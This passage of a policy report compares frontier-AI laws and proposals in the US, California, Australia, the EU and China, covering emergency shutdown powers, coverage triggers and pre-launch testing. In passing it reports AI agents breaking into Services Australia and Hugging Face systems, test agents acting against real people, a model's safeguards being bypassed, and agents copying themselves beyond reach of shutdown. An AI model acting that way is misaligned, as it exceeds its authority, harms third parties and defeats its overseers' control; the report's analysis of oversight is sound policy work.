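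A developer could request a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request and show that adequate evidence supports the order. Except for constitutional claims, a court could not review the case until there was a final order. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations could carry up to ten years in prison.

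The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called this emergency authority unique. It is stronger than anything in the June draft, but the threshold for using it is very high. There must be a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or crimes without supervision, or evading control. Neither the break-in at Hugging Face nor the Medicare breach did nearly that much harm, so the secretary could have acted only on evidence that the same models might soon do something far worse.

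Much of the rest of the bill would take time to start working. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first suitable licence. The emergency power has no such delay, so for a year or more the secretary might have the power to stop a model but no regular reports from licensed verifiers to help decide when to use it.

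### What the FRONTIER Act would take away

The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit appears to answer complaints developers might make about the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to Anthropic, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

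Whether the FRONTIER Act would have prevented this depends on the government's reasons. The restriction applies only to actions based at least substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that cited ordinary export policy or a lesser security concern could argue that it was free to use trade law, and a court would have to decide whether the cited reason was the real one.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this provision targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate employers and other deployers, protect children and apply general laws. An applicant whom the hiring product rejected unfairly would therefore keep any rights under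 state civil rights law.

The June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan measure would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The introduced bill overrides fewer laws, but its preemption has no end date, so a state that wanted stricter audits in 2031 would have to persuade Congress to change the law, even if the federal rules had proved inadequate by then. In September Roll Call described the measure as having a three-year limit, which matches the draft but not the introduced bill.

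### A kill switch and a power to block

On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed a separate bill that would require the most powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch", a means of shutting them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model. According to Roll Call, companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for failing to provide the switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

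This bill addresses a practical problem that a legal power to stop an AI system cannot solve. If an agent has copied itself to other computers, an order to its developer may come too late, and the developer may not know how to carry it out. A compulsory switch would make companies work on this problem before an emergency. But the bill does not make launch depend on a safety test, and it leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers.

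The two House bills also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorised such action and expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a company might challenge a Homeland Security order in the kind of emergency Lieu and Moran designed such orders for.

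In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating another bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would place a duty of care on AI developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models and would override state AI laws.

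A power to block release is closer to prior approval than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are, because the government could use it before the public had access to a model. How close depends on whether developers would have to wait for the government's decision. In September the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and they disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

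The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Thune was unsure whether the bill would gain any support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In the House, Lieu privately proposed creating a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won control in November, according to Solender.

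### California's plan for a state shutdown power

On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for state oversight of AI without waiting for Congress to act. They came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These powers would be much stronger than those in SB 53.

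The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A test before launch could come too late to enforce a cap, because a company could use an unreleased model to build a more capable one. The state would need to see how a developer uses AI in its own research, which would be much more intrusive than testing before launch. It would also need to distinguish a model that designs its successor from one that helps engineers write code.

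The shutdown authority in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) is only a recommendation, though the headline labels it "NEW", which could suggest that it already exists. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt it.

California has already put part of a system for independent testing into law. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two levels of standard in its analysis of a bill on AI auditors. The minimum level would test whether a system meets California's legal requirements, and the advanced level whether it substantially exceeds them. A company might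 want the advanced certificate to reassure customers, but developers with something to hide have the least incentive to seek it. For this reason, the November report recommends making independent oversight mandatory.

The FRONTIER Act would probably override the testing part of this plan, because its preemption clause covers any state requirement for audits or approval related to catastrophic risk. The clause does not mention emergency shutdown orders or limits on self-improvement, so California could argue that those powers would survive. That argument would have been weaker under the June draft, since a cap on self-improvement plainly regulates the development of AI models.

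### Australia's planned law

Following the review of the Medicare breach, Australia's government is planning a law for 2027 with legal duties and a regulator. The American proposals would have helped Australia little in that incident. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require developers to report to American officials, and the FRONTIER Act does not require them to notify a foreign agency whose computers an AI agent has entered.

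It is also doubtful whether the FRONTIER Act would have required any report. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a frontier model but does not explain the phrase. OpenAI could have argued that its agent was carrying out a research task by improper means and that the company could have stopped it at any time. If the breach counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, three days after its security team recorded it. Services Australia would still have depended on American officials to tell it about the breach.

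Australia therefore has good reason to write its own reporting duty. To help in a similar case, the duty would have to require the developer to tell the affected organisation as well as a regulator. A power to withdraw products from the Australian market would have helped less, because OpenAI was running the agent itself, not supplying it to Australian customers.

Enforcement against a foreign developer is the harder part. Australia has much the same difficulty as Britain because its main leverage is over companies that want Australian customers. But a duty to report a break-in promptly burdens a developer far less than a delayed launch, so a company is less likely to leave the market over it.

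### What a developer and a campaign group ask for

OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework. Its main requirements include evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports that allow comparison between companies, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make government contracts depend on meeting the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised the blueprint for relying on evaluation methods and other groundwork that do not yet exist. It argued that the requirements have to be met in sequence and that OpenAI has left out the early steps.

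OpenAI's support for such a framework is weak evidence that the rules would constrain it, because the company has a commercial interest in them. A large developer already employs people who test models and write safety reports, so the same duties would cost a smaller rival proportionately more. A single federal law could also replace several state laws. These interests don't make the requirements bad, and a developer knows better than most outsiders which tests are practical.

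Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a stricter law than the FRONTIER Act. It asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment when a developer violates clear standards or its model poses substantial risks to public safety. It also wants independent bodies to verify that specific systems are safe, in addition to auditing a company's general practices. The bill's emergency power applies only to imminent catastrophic risks, so a model dangerous enough to justify a pause under the group's proposal could remain on sale under the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the group nevertheless judged the bill better than the June draft.

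### The case against new federal powers

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thinks that AI companies can regulate themselves and that talk of AI wiping out humanity is overstated. He warned in September that a moratorium on AI development would end America's lead over China. None of the federal bills contains a moratorium, but his concern also applies to milder measures. If a government test delayed every American frontier model by three months, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, and American companies and hospitals would have to wait for better defences against cyberattack.

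This argument is strongest against compulsory tests or approval before launch. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, because most models would launch without waiting for permission. The burden would fall mainly on a developer whose model the secretary had found to be an imminent danger, although the secretary could be wrong.

Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and argues that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The June export controls support his claim about existing power. But the government imposed them without publishing a standard, so a company worried about arbitrary government action might prefer the FRONTIER Act's hearings and time limits.

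Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejects the word "hoax" but wants companies to work out first how to regulate themselves and what consequences rule-breakers should face. Congress could then put some of this into law. The Institute for Security and Technology's criticism of OpenAI's blueprint gives this view some support, because a legal duty to perform a test has little value until someone has developed a reliable test. But some duties do not depend on new science, and OpenAI did not need a better evaluation method to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach before September.

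Preemption makes a compromise harder. Developers and many Republicans want a federal law mainly because it would set a single national rule. Cantwell and many safety campaigners would accept such a rule only if it were strong enough to justify overriding the states, and conservatives such as Roy may reject preemption altogether. A weak federal law could therefore lose votes from both parties, and it could protect the public less than the state laws it replaced.

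### The proposals compared

| Law or proposal | Testing | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer publishes its own risk assessments | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer publishes a safety framework | None | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | None | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
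| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Compulsory Energy Department test before release | Launch depends on submitting to the test | Introduced; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private verifiers assess large developers | No emergency power; courts can issue injunctions | Discussion draft of June 2026; FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier provisions |
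| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced July 2026; referred to committees |
| House "kill switch" bill | Requires a means of shutdown, with no safety test before launch | Homeland Security can order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Introduced July 2026 |
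| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Government could block release, subject to challenge in court | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | Independent testing from training to deployment | State could order an emergency shutdown | Recommended 18 November 2026 |
| Australia's plan | Awaits a bill | Awaits a bill | Legislation due in 2027 |

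## Which systems are covered and what triggers a review

Most of the American proposals would not cover the hiring product because its vendor does not train frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the EU law, lists CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk AI. The two approaches use different triggers, the facts about a product or company that make a legal duty apply. A trigger can be based on what a product is for, how much computing power went into training a model, how much money the developer makes or what the model can do. A law can also let a regulator pick out individual models.

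### What the product is for

Article 6 of the AI Act makes a system high-risk in two ways. One concerns products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts. If the safety law requires an outside body to assess the product, an AI system is high-risk when it is the product itself or a safety component of it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a lift run more efficiently would normally not count.

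The other way is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The employment entry covers software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

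A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a person's assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But a listed system that profiles people, which includes predicting how well they will work, is always high-risk. The hiring product's vendor therefore could not claim the exemption by arguing that its rankings only prepare for the recruiter's decision.

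The developer makes this judgement first. If it claims an exception, it must write down its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the reasons. The product's purpose also depends on the developer's instructions, sales materials and technical documents, which gives the developer a motive to word them carefully. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder to avoid the high-risk category through wording. An assistant presented as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk unless its developer consistently excluded the listed uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the advertising showed recruiters sorting CVs. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according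 to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

A list of uses is easy to check before anyone builds a system, but it can cover too much. Annex III sets no minimum size, so a shop that filters forty job applications a year is using a high-risk system, as is a company that filters a million. The list also misses dangerous abilities that nobody advertises as a use, such as skill at cyberattack. The Commission can add uses, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Covering a harmful product outside those areas would require new legislation.

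### Computing power and revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, and training one with 100 billion parameters on the same text takes about 10^25.

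The EU sets two thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would start at 10^26 operations.

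The developer estimates the total training compute, either from its chips and how long they ran or from the size of the model and its training data. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 floating-point operations or learning that it will. Compute is useful as a trigger mainly because a regulator can learn about a powerful model before there is anything to test.

However, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, so its guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, while a smaller model counts as general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 in its consultation. The Commission raised the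 figure after concluding that the smaller models among its reference examples were non-commercial research projects.

A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer gains nothing by arguing merely to buy time. A developer could still stay below the threshold by planning a training run to stop at 9 × 10^24.

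Technical progress also makes any fixed threshold less suitable. Better training methods may reduce the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing will also push more ordinary models above it, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission has to keep the thresholds up to date, but no single number can cover dangerous models trained with fewer operations and also exclude ordinary models trained with more.

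Revenue is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts. New York's law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue indicates what a developer can afford and very little about its model. A new laboratory with billions from investors may have almost no sales, and a developer may earn nothing from an open-weight model it gives away. A company could also put its model in a subsidiary with little income, unless the law counts the whole group's revenue. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers also count spending on AI, but a rich start-up without revenue would still escape them. The EU uses turnover to set fines, but a small developer with a very powerful model still has the systemic-risk duties.

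### Measured capability and designation

A capability trigger is the one most directly tied to the danger itself. Under Trump's executive order, the National Security Agency applies such a trigger for cyber capabilities. The AI Act's capability trigger is relative, because it classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An older model could therefore stop qualifying once newer models surpass it, even though it could do as much harm as before.

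Another difficulty is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. A short screening test for every large model could solve this, but if the developer runs it without much effort, the score will be reassuringly low. Even honest testers will miss abilities they don't look for.

Under designation, a regulator decides which systems are covered. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It considers the model's size, training data, abilities, the tools it can use, and whether it works with special kinds of data such as biological sequences. It also considers the model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

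A developer cannot easily design a model to stay just outside such a flexible test, but it also cannot be sure in advance whether the test will apply. A popular, fairly harmless model might attract attention mainly because of its reach. After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and it needs new reasons. The greater weakness is that the Commission can designate only models it knows about, and developers of obscure models are unlikely to report them voluntarily.

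### When the EU rules apply

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. According to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. For now, the hiring product's vendor has none of these duties.

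A vendor that lawfully sells even one copy of a system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) This rule spares companies from reworking products they have already sold, but it rewards a vendor for launching early and then leaving the design alone, even if a new design would treat applicants more fairly. Because AI products change so often, the exemption may be short-lived for many vendors.

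### Changes after launch

Once the high-risk rules apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the legal requirements or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the developer described in advance do not count. The developer can therefore get a range of future updates assessed together, which is sensible if the range is narrow enough to test.

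A new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task, is a harder case. Suppose the vendor adds a sentence telling the hiring product to prefer applicants with unbroken careers. The model has not changed, but the product may now rank many mothers lower. If the vendor had not planned the change and it makes the product breach the requirements on bias, it is a substantial modification. A sentence asking for shorter explanations probably is not. The vendor has to test the effect of a change, because the number of words or lines of code changed is a poor guide to it.

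Added tools can matter more. If the product can now search applicants' social media, it will base its rankings on information that the first assessment did not cover. If it can also send rejection letters, it has gone from advising a recruiter to acting alone.

Responsibility can also shift when a customer fine-tunes a system, meaning that it trains the system further on its own data. An employer might fine-tune the hiring product on its past decisions and so reproduce the biases in them. If this is a substantial modification, the employer becomes the "provider" in EU law and takes over the vendor's duties for that version. The same can happen to an employer that sets up a general office assistant to rank applicants, if the assistant was not high-risk before. The original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system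 into a high-risk one.

If the developer replaces the model on its servers without notice, the hiring product changes even though its vendor has done nothing. The definition covers a change to the system but doesn't specify who must make it, so the vendor may need a new assessment without knowing it. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the two companies on the information and technical access the vendor needs. A careful vendor would use this agreement to demand notice of updates, or the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines that may clarify some of these responsibilities.

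The test for general-purpose models is simpler. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines generally presume this when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This spares thousands of companies that adapt models for ordinary work. But a small amount of carefully chosen training data can change what a model can do, and training on it will usually take far less than a third of the original compute.

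### Use inside the developer's own company

Much of the AI Act applies when a company first supplies a product to the EU market, but it can also apply to systems that companies build for themselves. An employer in the EU that builds a hiring system for its own use "puts it into service" and will have the same duties as a vendor.

Whether the Act covers an unreleased frontier model is less certain. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. On this reading, a model that answers a company's European customers is covered even if nobody can buy it. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before release, and a laboratory can describe much of its internal work that way.

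Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Andrš's example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role", according to OpenAI's own report. The argument is strongest where an unreleased model helps to run or build a product that Europeans use. It is weaker for a model that only carries out experiments in an American laboratory, because its developer has supplied nothing to the EU market. Models that help to design their successors fall in between, since this research may lead to next year's product. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

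A new law could avoid this argument by tying review to an event before launch, such as the end of training or the first time staff let a model act on the internet. California's SB 53 already covers internal use.

### Three products compared

Suppose the hiring product's vendor earns $20 million a year and licenses its model from someone else. A second company, which earns $10 billion a year, trains a frontier model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it through an interface on its own servers. A third, a start-up with no revenue, downloads an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, which another company trained on 10 trillion tokens. The start-up fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of biology papers and genetic sequences, then publishes the result.

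By the rule of thumb, the small model's original training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations and its fine-tuning took about 4.8 × 10^20, a thousandth as many.

| Trigger | Hiring product | Frontier model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use (EU) | Covered from 2 December 2027, unless an earlier version is exempt | A model alone is not a listed use; an assistant built on it may be covered | Probably not covered, since biology research is not in Annex III |
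| Training compute (EU) | Vendor trains no model; any duties fall on the model's developer | Covered; far above 10^25 | Original is general-purpose but far below 10^25; fine-tuning is far below one-third |
| Revenue ($500 million) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Measured capability | Unlikely to be covered | Covered if tests find dangerous or leading abilities | Covered if the law tests for biological risk; the EU's comparison with leading models may miss it |
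| Designation (EU) | Not available for a single system | Possible, but unnecessary given its compute | Possible if the model is still general-purpose and the Commission notices it |

The frontier model is the easiest to cover, while coverage of the hiring product depends almost entirely on the list of uses. The biology model might trigger a review only through a capability test or a designation. If the start-up developed it solely for scientific research, it might fall outside the AI Act altogether. Even a designation could come too late, after many people had downloaded copies.

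A lower compute threshold for biological models would help only partly. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would not have covered the model in this example, because its original developer trained it mostly on ordinary text. A capability test would be more reliable, but no regulator can test every small fine-tuned model. A regulator could more realistically require the developer of the original open-weight model to test, before release, how dangerous the model becomes after modest further training in biology.

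## How a test before launch would work

Once a law covers a product, someone has to decide what the developer must hand over, who examines it and which results are good enough for release. The British and American proposals mostly leave these details to future rules. The EU and China already have written, compulsory procedures, though the EU's will not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

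### Documents and access

A review normally begins with documents written by the vendor. For the hiring product, they would describe what the product is for, which model it runs on, what instructions that model receives, what tests the vendor has already run and which exact version it plans to sell. The documents help a tester decide where to look, but the vendor may not know about its product's worst faults.

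The tester therefore needs to use the product. An ordinary customer account is enough to submit thousands of invented CVs and compare the rankings. Such an account is a poor way to measure what a frontier model can do, so CAISI tests versions with reduced safeguards. A tester who has the model's parameters can also retrain it slightly, as anyone could after an open-weight release, but every extra copy of the parameters increases the risk of theft.

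Under Annex VII of the EU's AI Act, an outside body that carries out an assessment gets access in steps, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The assessor examines the technical documents and, where its task requires it, gets full access to the training and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the developer's own tests don't satisfy it, the assessor runs tests itself. It can examine the model's parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable methods have proved insufficient.

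These steps protect trade secrets. They work less well when a vendor has licensed its model from another company, because the vendor cannot hand over data or parameters it never had.

### What testers look for

AISI's first two years of testing covered cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). These subjects need different methods. To measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers can give it a practice network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. To test safeguards, they try to get the model to break its own rules. To find out how an agent behaves without supervision, they can give it a long task with an obstacle, such as a warning or restriction, and see whether it stops or finds a way round.

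To test the hiring product, a tester could submit the same CV twice, changing only the graduation year, and see whether the older applicant ranks lower. Bias by ethnicity or disability is harder to measure because the vendor may need sensitive data about real people. The AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this permission to deployers, so employers can now check how the product treats their own applicants.

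Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they had the same tools as a real attacker. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

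Tighter internet controls make a test safer but less like a real attack. A pause in testing would matter more if testing were compulsory. If the law made launch depend on a result from one government tester, it would have to set out what happens to models still waiting when that tester stops work.

### Who tests and who has to prove safety

Self-assessment is the cheapest arrangement. The developer knows its product best and can start testing long before launch, but it also wants to launch. California's SB 53 relies on self-assessment for frontier models, with some outside checking. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to verify it.

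An accredited third party is more independent, but the developer usually chooses and pays it, so lenient assessors may attract more customers. EU law limits this a little by requiring the developer to declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another assessor, though the developer can still choose the most lenient one at the start.

A government tester does not depend on fees from the companies it examines, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. Its weakness is limited capacity, since it may have to compete with AI companies for staff and test many models at once.

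The law also has to assign the burden of proof, whoever runs the test. In September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that companies have to prove their services are safe for citizens in order to operate in the EU (The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*). For many high-risk systems, however, this proof will be a declaration that the company signs after assessing itself, and an authority that doubts the declaration will have to investigate.

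The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. An unclear result keeps a model off the market if the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, but allows the launch if the authority has to show that it is dangerous.

### Release, conditions, delay or refusal

A regulator could also approve a product with conditions, since full approval and refusal would often both be bad options. It might allow the hiring product for office jobs, where the tests covered thousands of applications, but not yet for senior posts, where they covered thirty. It might let a developer supply a model with strong cyber skills only to vetted security companies. Conditions are useful only if someone can check that they are met, which is much easier when the model runs on the developer's servers.

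Delaying a launch makes sense when the developer can correct the fault and retest the product. The law then needs a rule about repeated attempts, because if test results vary slightly by chance, a product that is retested enough times will eventually pass.

The EU procedure includes most of these outcomes. If an outside assessor finds a system compliant, it issues a certificate, which can carry conditions. The certificate lasts up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III and up to five for AI in regulated products. An assessor that refuses must give detailed reasons, and the developer can appeal. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again, which for a small vendor could be almost as bad as a permanent refusal.

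### EU conformity assessment under Article 43

Most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act will never be assessed by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. Under Article 43, the developer instead checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, a procedure called "internal control".

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
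|---|---|
| Hiring, education, essential services and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The developer |
| Biometric system whose developer has fully applied official standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Biometric system where standards are missing or the developer has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, when it needs outside assessment | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
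| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Depends on the safety law for that product |

The vendor will therefore assess its own hiring product. It will sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and enter the product in the EU database. No official has to agree before the first employer uses it. The Commission can change this without a new Act of the legislature by extending the notified-body procedure to hiring or any other use in Annex III. Before doing so, it has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies for the extra work.

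For regulated products, the Omnibus makes clear that adding high-risk AI does not automatically bring in an outside assessor. If the product's own safety law lets a manufacturer assess itself after applying official standards, it keeps that option. But it must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. (Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.)

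The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, but it gives no numbers. The hiring product's vendor could decide that a two-point difference between age groups is acceptable, while a competitor allows five. A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the developer has to interpret the law itself and defend its interpretation later.

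The delay to these standards affects some developers more than others. If no standards or common specifications exist by December 2027, a company selling face recognition will have to find a notified body, while the hiring product's vendor can still assess its own product, with less guidance. Notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess AI under their existing status for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The rules for AI in products start in August 2028, so these bodies will need the new designation just as the compulsory work begins.

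Article 43 does not cover frontier models as such. Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, but they do not need a certificate before release. The Commission itself will assess some systems that need an outside assessor, mainly those built by the same company or group as the general-purpose model inside them.

### China's security assessment and filing

China regulates generative AI mainly by regulating its output. Its 2023 Interim Measures require providers to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if their services could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Developers generally do both before opening a service to the public. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* says an early draft of the safety requirements was meant to support these Measures with more detailed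 rules. A technical document for companies carrying out their own assessments followed in February 2024 (CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

The current version is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks that a service's answers should avoid. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Others include age or gender discrimination, privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement, and seriously inaccurate answers from services such as medical information. The company writes banks of test questions and samples from them.

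| Test | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people and at least 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Model refuses no more than 5% |

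The third test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. Its questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health. The company should update all three question banks at least once a month and assess the service again after an important update to the model.

A 90% pass mark allows 100 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000, but the questions are meant to provoke unsafe answers, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The small samples are a bigger weakness than the pass mark. A model that would refuse only 93% of the questions it should refuse still has about a one in ten chance of passing a test of 300. If the company can try five times with new questions, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%.

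The company also writes the questions, so it could choose easy ones. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and the test method does not require the company to use different questions for the final assessment. If the company reuses the same ones, a high score might show only that the model has learned those questions.

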